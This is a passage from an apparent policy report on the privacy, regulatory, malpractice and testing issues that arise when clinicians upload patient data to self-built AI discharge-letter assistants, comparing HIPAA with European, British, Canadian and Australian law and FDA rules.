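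OCR has also penalised late notice alone. In 2017, Presence Health, a hospital network in Illinois, paid $475,000 after notifying patients, the media and HHS about six weeks late. OCR counted each day of delay as a separate violation. After an AI incident, the hospital controls when it gives notice. If its compliance office spends three months debating whether OpenAI "acquired" the letters, the delay could turn a small violation into a larger one.

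Neither the fullest account of the Bayview incident nor 葉's report on the Washington and Weill Cornell incidents mentions a federal penalty. OCR investigations often take years, so the lack of a fine by December 2026 does not show that OCR considers these uploads harmless. OCR warned about AI vendors in April, and hospitals can reasonably expect an AI case eventually, but physicians do not yet have a settlement to guide what they upload.

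### What can happen to the clinician

OCR fines the covered entity, so an employed physician doesn't pay. But the physician can face federal prosecution under 42 U.S.C. 1320d-6. Anyone who knowingly discloses identifiable health information in violation of HIPAA faces up to a year in prison and a $50,000 fine. The maximum rises to five years for acting under false pretences, and to ten years and $250,000 for intending to sell or use the information for commercial advantage, personal gain or malicious harm.

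The Justice Department concluded in 2005 that "knowingly" requires knowledge of the facts, but not that the act is illegal. Read strictly, that could cover a physician who knows that the letters name patients and are going to OpenAI. Prosecutors have mostly pursued people who stole, sold or misused records, so a trial over an upload meant to speed up discharge letters seems very unlikely. A clinician who sells an assistant with 40 real letters inside it faces much more risk because of the commercial motive.

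An article in an emergency medicine journal, *Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act Liability* (2026), examines the more typical case of an emergency physician who inadvertently breaks HIPAA by using a public AI tool. For that physician, the employer and the licensing board matter more than a prosecutor. Under state standards of professional conduct, a board can reprimand a physician, impose conditions on a licence or suspend it. Boards rely heavily on complaints and reports, so, like OCR, they have trouble learning about a private account.

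State attorneys general can also enforce HIPAA. The HITECH Act lets them sue in federal court on behalf of their state's residents, and many can also use state privacy and consumer protection laws. HIPAA damages in these suits are low, at up to $100 per violation and $25,000 a year for violations of the same provision. An attorney general is more likely to take an interest in a case involving 3,182 patients than one involving 40, and more likely to sue the hospital than the clinician.

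Patients cannot sue under HIPAA, because it gives them no private right of action. They can complain to OCR, and in some states they can sue for negligence or breach of confidentiality and cite HIPAA as evidence of how a careful hospital behaves. Mrs Doyle would still have to show that the upload harmed her, and she will probably never learn about it if the hospital doesn't find the project.

### How much goes unreported

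The AI uploads in this account that became public in 2026 came from five institutions: Bayview, Loma Linda, Weill Cornell and the two Washington facilities. In the Wolters Kluwer Health survey, 15% of providers admitted to using an unapproved AI tool. At that rate, a hospital with 1,000 doctors and nurses would have about 150 users of unapproved tools.

The two figures measure different things, so comparing them does not show that hospitals catch almost nobody. The survey counted people who had used a tool, many of whom may never have entered patient data, and one reported incident may cover dozens of uploads by the same person. The count of five institutions is also incomplete. A hospital may have found an upload but did not have to report it because its risk assessment concluded that the probability of compromise was low. Another may have reported a breach of 40 patients to HHS in its yearly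 batch without any press coverage.

The Washington incidents show how easily the public could miss small cases. They affected 12 patients at Lake Burien Transitional Care Facility and four at Western State Hospital, according to 葉. Both numbers are far below the threshold for notifying the media or appearing on HHS's public list. The incidents became public, but HIPAA did not require that.

Calculating an accurate detection rate would require the number of unlawful uploads, which nobody has, and the number that hospitals found, including those they kept in their logs. HHS receives the reports of small breaches and could publish how many involved AI tools, which would give hospitals one of the two numbers. For now, the comparison supports only a rough judgement that a physician who uses a personal phone has little reason to expect to be caught.

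### Would fear of dismissal be enough?

A hospital manager might reply that federal penalties hardly matter, because no physician wants to be fired for uploading a discharge letter. Dismissal has some advantages as a deterrent. It needs no new law, it punishes the person who chose to upload the letters, and it can follow within days. It may also cost a physician far more than OCR would charge the hospital.

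A worker at Washington state's Health Care Authority regularly emailed spreadsheets of Medicaid patient data to her brother, a technician at another state department. The pair told investigators that she wanted technical help with the spreadsheets, according to Nextgov's *Brother-Sister Email Exchanges Breached Washington Medicaid Patient Data* (2016). Today she might well have asked a chatbot for that help. Both siblings lost their jobs, and the state referred the case to federal officials.

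The threat of dismissal did not stop the worker, whose emails continued for almost three years and exposed the data of 91,000 people, the HIPAA Journal reported. Officials found out only because a whistleblower told them. The case shows how a severe penalty can fail when discovery is unlikely and the person thinks of the act as getting help with work. It can't show how many other workers the threat deterred, since they never made the news.

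Employers also seem to respond to AI uploads more leniently than the manager's argument assumes. Bayview responded with more training and reminders about approved tools, and the Washington facilities told their staff to delete the data. When an employee at Hawaii State Hospital put a colleague's Social Security number into ChatGPT in 2025, the hospital appears to have responded with counselling, according to the Hawaii Department of Health's *Report of Security Breach by the Hawaii State Hospital, Department of Health*. That was staff data, so HIPAA probably didn't apply. Employers often keep discipline confidential, so some of these people may have faced harsher discipline than was reported.

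Washington's Department of Social and Health Services (DSHS), which runs the two mental health facilities, responded more severely when an employee looked at client records for reasons unrelated to work. DSHS announced in a 2026 notice that it had immediately cut off the employee's access and was cooperating with police. The difference is defensible, because snooping is a worse motive than wanting to finish case summaries sooner. But a clinician who sees how colleagues are treated may conclude that the penalty for an AI upload is a training module.

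A hospital could dismiss everyone it catches making an unlawful upload. That would probably deter some clinicians who use hospital computers, where a filter might catch them. It would do less to deter uploads from personal phones, and it would give junior colleagues who see a senior physician's shared project a reason not to report it. Many hospitals would also hesitate to dismiss a surgeon they had spent a year recruiting, and staff would soon notice if only nurses lost their jobs.

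Federal penalties give the hospital itself a reason to look for uploads, which dismissal can't do. Without them, a hospital that finds an upload has to pay for 3,182 letters and faces a week of bad press, both of which it could avoid by never checking. The penalties are weak here too, because they are capped and OCR rarely learns of small cases, but they at least make deliberate ignorance a risk. Dismissal works best as the sanction for people who hide an upload after the hospital has given them an approved tool, a clear rule and a safe way to admit what they did.

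## How Europe, Britain, Canada and Australia handle the same conduct

A hospital physician in Rotterdam or Leeds can build the same discharge-letter assistant in an afternoon, but a different kind of law applies than in the United States. HIPAA binds certain organisations in the health care industry, whereas the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, binds nearly everyone who handles information about identifiable people for more than private purposes. Britain kept its own version, the UK GDPR, when it left the EU. Canada and Australia have their own laws, and some of the rules vary by province or state.

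### The 40 letters under the GDPR

The GDPR divides responsibility between controllers, who decide why and how to process personal data, and processors, who handle it on a controller's behalf. Processing includes almost anything done with the data, even storing it, so the American distinction between use and disclosure matters much less. The hospital is the controller of the discharge letters. OpenAI would be its processor if the hospital had bought a workspace and told OpenAI what to do with the notes. A physician who follows the hospital's instructions is neither a controller nor a processor, much as an American physician is part of the hospital's workforce.

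The cash-only psychiatrist, whom HIPAA doesn't cover, is a controller like any other practice. A physician who takes the 40 letters to a new job probably becomes a controller too, because the physician now decides what to use the letters for. A regulator could then fine the physician directly, whereas OCR can't fine an employee.

A personal account also changes OpenAI's role. In *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, NHS England advises hospitals on "ambient scribes", AI tools that listen to a consultation and draft the notes. It warns that a supplier may be a joint controller if the supplier determines a significant part of why and how the data is processed. A vendor that trains models on consumer chats is using them for its own purpose, which makes it hard to classify the vendor as only a processor of those chats. The same reasoning should apply to a tool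 that drafts letters from pasted text.

The GDPR bans the processing of health data unless an exception applies. One exception covers providing health care and managing health services, if the people handling the data have a duty of professional secrecy. Drafting Mrs Doyle's letter easily fits this exception. Using the old letters might fit too if the hospital itself had decided to use them to improve its letters. HIPAA's permission for operations leads to roughly the same result.

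In England, though, the physician must also respect the common law duty of confidentiality. For a letter about a patient's own care, NHS England relies on the patient's implied consent. That consent is harder to infer when the assistant uses old letters about 40 people who went home months ago and get no care from it. An American hospital could probably justify using those letters, but an English one would have more trouble.

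The GDPR's data minimisation rule has no general exemption for treatment. Personal data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose requires, whether the physician reads a chart, sends it to another doctor or pastes it into an assistant. A European privacy officer therefore doesn't have to work out whether an AI vendor falls within a treatment exemption, but still has to decide how much of a 20-year chart one letter needs. The GDPR is no more precise about this than HIPAA, although the word "adequate" helps a little because it gives the physician a reason to include Mrs Doyle's old stomach bleed.

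The storage limit is more useful. It lets a controller keep identifiable data only as long as the purpose requires. NHS England tells organisations to delete other copies once the finished record is stored where it belongs. Organisations using an AI scribe could delete the recording and transcript after a clinician signs off the summary, unless they need them to monitor the tool. A physician who did the same would delete each chat after signing the letter, and the project would never accumulate data on 290 patients.

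The hospital needs a written contract with its processor, and many of the terms resemble those of a business associate agreement. The contract must also describe the data and the duration of the processing, and limit the processor to the hospital's documented instructions. An employed physician would have the same difficulty signing it for the hospital as in the United States. If the notes go to servers outside Europe, the hospital also needs a legal ground for the transfer, such as contract clauses approved by the European Commission. HIPAA has no general restriction on sending data abroad.

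A controller must do a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. NHS England considers this highly likely to be a legal requirement for a scribe, because the data is sensitive, the scale is usually large and the technology is new. HIPAA's risk analysis is mainly about security, but the European assessment also covers whether the processing is necessary. The controller would therefore have to explain why the assistant needs 40 real letters rather than invented ones.

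Solo doctors may escape this duty, because the GDPR's introductory text advises against treating an individual physician's patient records as large-scale processing.

### Whether coded letters are still personal data

Under the GDPR, data is anonymous only if nobody could identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use, taking account of cost, time and technology. This is closer to HIPAA's Expert Determination than to Safe Harbor, which lists 18 identifiers to remove. If the physician didn't realise that Mrs Doyle's old job identified her, her stripped note could pass Safe Harbor but would probably fail the European test, which doesn't depend on what the physician realises.

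The European test protects patients with rare diseases or unusual jobs much better than a list of identifiers does. It is also harder to follow, because a physician can check a letter against a list more easily than they can estimate what a stranger might find with a search engine.

The two systems differ most over coded data. Safe Harbor allows the physician to number the letters and keep a private key to the patients' names. Under the GDPR this is pseudonymisation, and the letters remain personal data for the hospital, which has the key.

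On 4 September 2025, in EDPS v SRB, the EU Court of Justice addressed a long-running dispute over whether coded data is also personal for a recipient without the key. The case began after the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed and the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had to decide whether to compensate the bank's former shareholders and creditors (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P*, 2025).

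The SRB collected comments and replaced the commenters' names with random codes that only the SRB could link back to them, as datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement* explains. It then shared coded data with its contractor, Deloitte, but had not told the commenters that Deloitte would receive it, according to A&O Shearman's *CJEU clarifies concept of personal data for a transfer of pseudonymised data*. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB had broken its duty to inform them. A lower court annulled that finding in 2023, and the EDPS appealed.

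The Court of Justice set aside the lower court's judgment. It held that coded data is not automatically personal for everyone who receives it. That depends on circumstances such as whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person (Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice clarifies the concept of personal data*). But Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) explains that the duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on the controller's position when it collects the data. The SRB had the key, so it couldn't avoid this duty on the ground that Deloitte didn't.

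The ruling concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions. Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* points out that the regulation's definition of personal data is identical to the GDPR's, so the reasoning also applies to the GDPR. The ruling does not bind British courts.

Suppose the Rotterdam physician replaces the patients' identifying details in the 40 letters with codes, leaves the key at the hospital and uploads the letters to OpenAI. If OpenAI has no reasonable way to identify the patients, the letters may not be personal data for OpenAI. They are still personal data for the hospital, so it needs a lawful basis for sharing them and has to tell patients about recipients such as OpenAI.

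OpenAI might also be able to identify some of the patients using the physician's name and a web search. The ruling will probably help a research team that has thoroughly removed identifying details from its data set more than a physician with a folder of letters.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR and other digital laws. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes the package as an attempt to cut businesses' compliance costs. It would write the recipient's perspective into the definition of personal data. The member states' position, announced on 21 October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), instead keeps the existing definition and adds wording on pseudonymisation, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The final text has yet to be negotiated, so the existing definition still applies,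 read in the light of the ruling.

### A Dutch practice and an Ontario hospital

In August 2024 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, warned employers about chatbots. Its *Caution* (2024) says it had received several reports of data breaches in which employees had shared personal data, including patients' data, with an AI chatbot. The authority was concerned that the companies behind the chatbots could gain unauthorised access to the data. It counted these cases as breaches even though the employees had typed the data in themselves.

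Alston & Bird report a Dutch case in which an employee of a medical practice entered patients' medical data into an AI chatbot against the employer's instructions. Dutch News' *Dutch privacy watchdog warns firms that use AI chatbots* (2024) identifies the employee as a family doctor's assistant and the chatbot as based on ChatGPT. The tech company behind the chatbot stored the data on its servers and may have used it for training.

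A regulator hears about a small case like this quickly partly because of the GDPR's reporting deadline. The table compares how the two laws apply to a hospital that discovers the project with 40 letters.

| | HIPAA | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the regulator | Within 60 days after the end of the calendar year | Within 72 hours where feasible, unless a risk to patients is unlikely |
| Telling the patients | Within 60 days, unless the hospital can show a low probability of compromise | Without undue delay, but only if the risk to them is likely to be high |
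| Compensation | No right to sue under HIPAA | A right to claim for harm, including distress |
| Highest fine | About $2.2 million a year for violations of one provision | €20 million, or 4% of worldwide turnover for a company if that is higher |

The Dutch authority would therefore learn about the 40 letters long before OCR would, but Dutch patients might be less likely than American patients to hear about them. Hospitals also face less risk than the maximum fines suggest, because each EU country decides whether its regulator may fine public bodies.

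The most detailed case comes from Ontario, Canada, where the Personal Health Information Protection Act (PHIPA) makes hospitals and other "custodians" responsible for patient data. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025) is a letter to a hospital where an AI transcription tool, Otter.ai, recorded a virtual meeting about liver patients on 23 September 2024.

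The account belonged to a physician who had left the hospital in June 2023. The meeting's organiser had never removed him from the invitation, which he had received at his personal email address, contrary to hospital policy. Fifteen months after leaving, he installed Otter.ai on his own device. The tool found the invitation in his personal calendar, joined the meeting without notice and recorded it. The transcript included the names, diagnoses and treatment of the seven patients the physicians discussed. The hospital found out because the tool emailed a summary and a link to the transcript to the people on the invitation.

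Nobody had decided to upload anything. The same thing could happen to a clinician who gives an assistant access to a calendar or email account and forgets what is in it. The hospital had trained this physician in privacy in 2021 and 2022, but the training did not cover AI tools.

The hospital told 65 recipients to delete the email. Of these, 53 confirmed that they had deleted it or never received it, and the other 12 appeared to have left the hospital. The hospital also told the former physician to ask Otter.ai to delete the recording, but he did not respond. The commissioner's office said the hospital, as the custodian, should have asked Otter.ai directly. A hospital in this position should probably ask the company directly and also tell the physician to ask.

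The hospital reported the breach and wrote to the patients on 17 December, 85 days after the meeting. If it noticed the automatic email on the day of the meeting, it would have missed HIPAA's 60-day limit. The office's eight recommendations included auditing how the hospital removes departing staff from its systems and calendars, and making hosts approve each participant in meetings about patients, but none concerned the delay.

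The letter imposed no penalty, although the hospital's new training warns of fines of up to $200,000 for individuals and $1 million for organisations. Ontario was also lenient with a hospital that reported in April 2023 that a physician had looked at records without authorisation. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario found the hospital itself in breach of its duties on security and information practices, but held no formal review because the hospital had responded well. Ontario hospitals are thus responsible for their physicians' conduct much as American hospitals are.

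The Ontario commissioner followed the Otter.ai case with detailed guidance on AI scribes in early 2026. Baker McKenzie's *Canada Ontario AI scribe guidance signals emerging regulatory baseline* (2026) explains that the guidance is directed at custodians. Other provinces have their own guides, and IAPP's *Canada's provincial DPAs discuss approach to medical AI scribe guidance* reports that differences between their health privacy laws complicate the advice. A physician who moves between provinces may have to learn new rules.

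### Telling patients or asking them

HIPAA lets a hospital use a contracted AI tool for treatment without telling the patient. Under British and Australian guidance, providers should tell patients when they use an AI scribe.

NHS England published new guidance on scribes in April 2026 with input from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. According to Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026), the main message is that clinicians don't need explicit consent for individual care but must be open about the tool. In the part for clinicians, NHS England tells them to inform patients at the start of a session and to respect a refusal.

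In England, a patient's refusal is final under the common law duty of confidentiality, so the clinician can't use the AI scribe. An American patient can ask a hospital to restrict how it uses her records, but the hospital can usually say no, so she probably couldn't keep a scribe out of her appointment. In either country, a patient can object only if she knows about the scribe, and a physician who secretly uses one through a personal account won't tell her.

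NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* is written for hospitals' technology leaders and explicitly not for individuals who want to use tools without their organisation's supervision. It assumes that an organisation chooses the product, documents its safety and does an impact assessment. A national registry lists suppliers that have certified their own compliance with NHS standards. Hospitals may run pilots for up to four months, but not to avoid the rules.

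A clinician can follow this without knowing any data protection law, because they only have to check whether their employer has approved the tool. If the approved tool writes poor letters, the only option it leaves a physician is to ask for a better one.

Ahpra, the agency that registers Australia's health practitioners, expects clinicians to get informed consent, whereas an English physician only has to tell the patient about a scribe. Ahpra's *Meeting your professional obligations when using Artificial Intelligence in healthcare*, in the version reviewed in August 2024, tells practitioners to involve patients in the decision to use any AI tool that needs their personal data, and ideally to note the answer in the record. Ahpra also addresses practitioners personally, through the codes of conduct that apply to them wherever they work, so the rule has some force against a clinician who builds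 an assistant.

The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Clinical Use Guide* (2025) tells clinicians to use only tools that their organisation has authorised or supplied. It calls for explicit consent if a tool shares patient data or reuses it, for example for training. Australian law allows storage abroad where the protection is equivalent, but the Commission admits that clinicians can rarely judge equivalence. It therefore advises confirming that the data stays in Australia, which clinicians can do by emailing the vendor.

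The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the national privacy regulator, gives the plainest advice. Its *Guidance on privacy and the use of commercially available AI products* recommends that organisations put no personal information, and particularly no sensitive information, into publicly available AI tools. This is best practice rather than a legal ban, but it is easy to remember, and OCR has issued nothing comparable for American clinicians.

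Under Australia's Privacy Act, an organisation that collected health information for one purpose may use it for another only with consent, under a specific exception, or if the new purpose is directly related and the patient would reasonably expect it. The privacy regulator, the OAIC, thinks that reasonable expectation may be hard to establish for AI. A patient who expects a discharge letter to go to the family doctor is unlikely to expect it to be used to show a chatbot how to write. A private Australian practice would therefore find it difficult to justify using the old letters this way. Most public hospitals there come under state law instead.

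### How Britain pursues insiders

On 12 November 2026 the ICO's chief executive, Paul Arnold, wrote to more than 200 senior health leaders about staff who look at medical records without a legitimate reason. According to the ICO's *UK health sector warned to tackle medical record snooping* (2026), the regulator had received and assessed more than 300 reports of unauthorised access from the health sector between January and mid-October.

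Arnold asked each leader for a personal assurance that their organisation controls who can see records, monitors for suspicious access, makes sure all staff know the rules, and acts when something goes wrong. Leaders who had not reviewed these measures in the past six months were to do so within three months. This puts pressure on a named executive before the next breach, whereas OCR usually gets involved after one.

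The ICO can also prosecute staff. Section 170 of the Data Protection Act 2018 makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly obtain, disclose or keep personal data without the controller's consent. Its wording could cover a physician who uploads letters against hospital policy, or who keeps the project after changing jobs. A physician who reasonably believed that the hospital would have agreed has a defence, and the only penalty is a fine.

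The ICO has prosecuted 16 healthcare staff in the past decade for unlawfully accessing records. That is fewer than two a year, compared with 300 reports in under ten months, though many of the reports may not have involved a crime. A clinician who was trying to finish letters sooner seems about as unlikely to be prosecuted as one in the United States.

The four assurances would do little about the discharge-letter project, which involves no snooping. But the ICO could easily extend the method with one more letter, asking the same executives to confirm that staff know which AI tools they may use and that the hospital offers one that can do the job. Having to sign the answer would give an executive a reason to check both points.

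Australia is trying quicker sanctions. On 3 December 2026, the OAIC (2026) announced that it had used new powers to issue infringement and compliance notices for the first time. It is too early to tell whether clinicians will pay attention to them.

### Is the clinician more constrained in practice?

On paper, health data law can mostly govern clinicians who build their own AI assistants. The Rotterdam physician has to delete old chats, can't avoid the law by replacing patients' names with codes in the letters, and could face a claim from a patient. An Australian practitioner may have to ask permission.

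HIPAA is stricter than the GDPR in a few ways. It protects patients' records for 50 years after death, while the GDPR doesn't cover information that concerns only dead people, though national laws on medical confidentiality often do. HIPAA's Safe Harbor method is also more rigid than the European test for anonymity. It requires removing an exact discharge date even from a letter that could describe thousands of people, whereas a European expert might reasonably leave the date in.

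These rules have not been shown to make clinicians comply better. The Swedish physicians who described using unauthorised tools were all subject to the GDPR. The Dutch employee had been instructed not to enter the data, and the Ontario physician ignored a hospital policy on email addresses. These cases show that strict rules don't stop everyone, but they are too few to show how often clinicians break them. The Swedish and American surveys are also hard to compare because they asked different questions, about two years apart.

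Ranking countries by their number of reported breaches would be misleading. A regulator that requires a report within 72 hours will hear about more small incidents than one that accepts a yearly batch, even if clinicians in both countries behave identically. Britain's 300 reports could mean that its hospitals have a serious snooping problem, or that they have become better at detecting snooping.

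A fair comparison would require asking clinicians in several countries the same questions and recording which tools their employers provide. Some clinicians in the Wolters Kluwer Health survey turned to unapproved tools because they lacked a good approved one. If that is also part of the reason elsewhere, a hospital in Leeds with a good letter-writing tool could have fewer secret projects than a hospital in Boston without one, and little of the difference would be due to the GDPR.

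## What privacy compliance does not check: whether the assistant is right

Suppose the hospital does everything US privacy law requires. The physician rebuilds the discharge-letter assistant in a hospital workspace with a valid BAA, uses invented letters as examples, pastes in only the notes from Mrs Doyle's current admission, and deletes the chat after signing the letter.

The letter tells her regular doctor that the hospital stopped apixaban, her blood thinner, before the operation. It doesn't mention that the hospital restarted it, and apixaban is missing from the list of drugs she went home with. The physician's own instructions, which call for every change in medication on a single page, may have contributed, because a drug that she took before admission and still takes at discharge is arguably not a change. Her doctor also reads that she had a low haemoglobin and needed a transfusion,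 so the omission looks deliberate. If she takes apixaban to prevent strokes and her doctor doesn't renew it, she could have one.

HIPAA's Security Rule requires the hospital to protect stored records from improper alteration, and its Privacy Rule lets patients ask for corrections, but neither requires anyone to check that a new letter is complete.

### How often AI summaries leave things out

Stanford tested an AI tool for discharge summaries, MedAgentBrief, on a 24-bed hospital unit for ten weeks in 2025. Each morning the unit's 11 physicians received a draft for every patient, which they could use, edit or ignore. They used AI text in 57% of 384 discharges and gave detailed feedback on 100 summaries. According to Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026), 25% had omissions, 20% had inaccuracies and 2% had invented content (hallucinations).

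Most of these errors were minor. Physicians rated 88 of the 100 unedited summaries as having no potential for harm, and only one as likely to cause moderate harm. That summary reported a switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics but omitted that the patient had finished the treatment course and was taking the tablets to prevent a different problem. Independent reviewers later decided that it posed no risk.

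The pilot was small, and physicians may have commented on an unrepresentative set of summaries. It also used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. But a better model would not fix all the omissions, because it still would not receive some of the missing information. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) explains that many of the missing items were events after the overnight draft or laboratory results stored outside the notes.

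A self-built assistant may well do worse than Stanford's tool, which drafted each summary, refined it, checked it for hallucinations and linked each statement to its source note. The discharge-letter assistant does little more than follow one set of instructions. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, the multi-step process captured more key facts than a single prompt did with every model the team used.

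Physicians make mistakes in these letters too. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compared AI summaries with physicians' summaries for 100 hospital stays in San Francisco. Twenty-two senior physicians scored them without knowing which were which. The AI summaries averaged 2.91 errors and the physicians' averaged 1.82, although overall quality was similar. The AI summaries were more concise but less comprehensive, and reviewers rated their potential for harm as low but higher than that of the physicians' summaries. The analysis dates from July 2024, so current models may now match physicians.

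Leaving drugs out of discharge letters is also an old problem. *Unintended medication discrepancies across key stages of the in-hospital medication process* found at least one unintended discrepancy in the discharge letters of 60 of 176 patients, and about 80% of the discrepancies were missing drugs. Roughly half had begun at admission and persisted through the stay. An assistant that summarised those patients' notes accurately would probably have repeated those errors.

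### When FDA would regulate the assistant

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Congress excluded some software that supports clinicians' decisions, and FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), sets out four conditions for the exclusion. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work from medical information about a patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines. It must support a health professional's judgement without replacing it, and it must let the professional independently review the basis for any recommendation.

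The guidance gives "discharge papers" as an example of a patient summary that can qualify. It also describes software that gathers medication needs and follow-up instructions to help a professional assemble those papers, which is very close to what the physician built. An FDA official confirmed in March that a language model can also qualify, provided that the clinician can review the basis for its recommendations, in the town hall recorded in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026).

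Small changes to the assistant could alter the answer.

| What the assistant does | Probable status |
|---|---|
| Drafts a discharge letter from the notes | Not a device, if the physician can check the draft against them |
| Lists follow-up options for the physician to consider | Not a device, on the same condition |
| Interprets the heart tracing itself, rather than the cardiologist's report | Device |
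| Warns that a patient on the ward may have sepsis | Device |
| Advises Mrs Doyle directly about her apixaban | Device, because its user is a patient |

Even in the last three cases, the physician would probably be exempt from most of FDA's requirements. Under FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022), a licensed practitioner who makes a medical app solely for their own practice, and doesn't promote it for general use by others, is not a manufacturer and so doesn't have to register with FDA or apply for approval. FDA gives the example of a doctor who builds a phone-based heart recorder and gives it to patients. Other physicians in the same group practice may use it too, so sharing an assistant with two junior colleagues might not make the physician a manufacturer, but promoting it to physicians elsewhere would.

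OpenAI may not be the manufacturer either. FDA's policy exempts companies that supply general-purpose platforms and don't promote them for medical device functions. But OpenAI markets a version of ChatGPT to clinicians, so whether it is exempt depends on the uses it promotes for that version.

Both documents are non-binding, and FDA is still revising its approach. The HIPAA Journal's *HHS Provides Update on its Artificial Intelligence RFI* (2026) reports that the agency is working on clearer boundaries and on proposals for autonomous medical AI. For now, FDA is very unlikely to review the discharge-letter assistant before it drafts a letter about a real patient.

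### The non-discrimination rule

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule under it, 45 CFR 92.210, applies that prohibition to "patient care decision support tools". A covered organisation must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them.

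The definition is broad enough to include a homemade tool. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* notes that it covers even the flowcharts that staff use for triage, so a hospital couldn't argue that the assistant is too informal to count. Nearly every discharge letter also gives the patient's age and sex. However, the rule covers only tools that support clinical decisions. An assistant that ranks patients for rehabilitation places clearly does that, but one that drafts letters may not, even though the next doctor will base decisions on the letter.

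The rule would also not address an assistant that left drugs out of all patients' letters equally often. The rule would be relevant if, for example, the assistant left out more drugs for patients who need an interpreter, perhaps because their notes are shorter. The physician would be unlikely to notice such a pattern from five letters a week. A hospital could look for it across thousands of letters, but only if it knew about the assistant.

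OCR enforces this rule as well as HIPAA. According to Paubox's summary of OCR's letter on the subject, OCR expects organisations to know what goes into their tools, ask vendors about training data, train staff to recognise discriminatory results and let a human override the tool. A hospital can attempt all of this, but a solo doctor, who can override a draft, is unlikely to learn much by asking OpenAI about its training data.

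The main duties have applied since May 2025. A federal court later struck down the 2024 rule's gender identity provisions, but HHS announced in June 2026 that OCR would continue to enforce the rest. Enforcement may still be uneven. The American College of Radiology noted that several of HHS's online compliance resources had disappeared and that policy priorities were changing.

### Malpractice and disclosure to patients

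Malpractice law applies directly to the physician who built the assistant. The details vary by state, but a patient generally has to prove that a clinician failed to take reasonable care and that this caused harm. It makes little difference whether the physician typed a faulty letter, dictated it or had an assistant draft it. If the physician is an employee, the hospital will usually be liable too.

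But a malpractice claim requires an injury. To sue after a stroke, Mrs Doyle must discover that the letter left out apixaban and show that her doctor would otherwise have kept her on it. If her doctor notices the omission and phones the hospital in time, she has no injury to sue over, and the assistant may make the same mistake the next day. The threat of a lawsuit gives the physician using the assistant a reason to read drafts carefully, but it doesn't make a missing drug easier to find.

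Good privacy practice can also make errors harder to trace. Deleting each chat, for example, destroys the record of what the assistant received and wrote. Nobody could then tell whether the assistant left out apixaban or the physician never pasted in the note about restarting it. A hospital could avoid this by keeping the draft in its own record system for a fixed period.

Some states require clinicians to tell patients when they use AI. According to Paubox, states passed 33 health AI laws in 2025, and a Texas law in force since January 2026 requires written disclosure when providers use AI in diagnosis or treatment. HIPAA would count a discharge letter as treatment, but Texas may define treatment differently. California's AB 3030 requires a notice on clinical messages that health facilities and physicians' offices generate with AI and send to patients, unless a licensed provider has read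 and reviewed the message. It would not apply to Mrs Doyle's letter, which goes to her doctor, and a leaflet on hip exercises would be exempt once the physician had reviewed it.

These laws may not last in their present form, because a December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to look for state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. Even if they do, Mrs Doyle would learn from a notice that AI helped write about her care, but not that a drug was missing.

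### Nobody has to test the assistant

FDA's rules are written mainly for manufacturers, while the non-discrimination rule and most disclosure laws are written for institutions and practices. When a company sells a device to a hospital, someone other than the user has usually tested it. A physician who builds an assistant designs it, decides that it is good enough and then relies on it. None of these rules clearly requires anyone else to test an assistant that a clinician builds for personal use.

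The physician will probably test the assistant by reading a few drafts, which is much weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the assistant omits a drug from one letter in ten. Five test letters would all be complete 59% of the time, and 20 would all be complete 12% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing the problem, the physician would need to check about 30 letters, which is six weeks' work at five letters a week. At that rate, the assistant would send out about 25 faulty letters a year if nobody corrected them.

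Testing also has to continue, because the vendor can replace the model behind the assistant while the physician's instructions stay the same. The most useful test needs real charts, with their late changes and contradictory notes, although invented letters are safer for privacy. A hospital can run that test in its own workspace as quality improvement, and it has good reason to, since withholding part of a chart to protect privacy may itself cause omissions.

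Automated checks could help find what an AI summary leaves out. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, trained a model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which details clinicians include in their summaries, then used it to flag details that an AI summary had left out. Two clinicians reviewed up to ten flagged items for each of 25 summaries. On average, at least one clinician judged 5.6 items per summary to be meaningful omissions. Each check took less than 20 seconds and cost at most 13 cents. The code is public, but a hospital's technical staff would be much better able to set it up than a ward physician.

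### Is the physician's signature enough?

Many physicians would consider all this excessive. They already keep private notes, correct junior doctors' drafts and build spreadsheets to calculate doses, and no regulator inspects any of it. The physician who signs a letter is responsible for it. FDA's exemption for practitioners fits this view. Requiring a formal study for every set of instructions would also end most self-built assistants, including the good ones.

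The argument is strong when the physician knows the patient well and compares the draft with the chart. It also has some support from the Stanford pilot, where physicians reviewed every draft they used and reported no severe harm.

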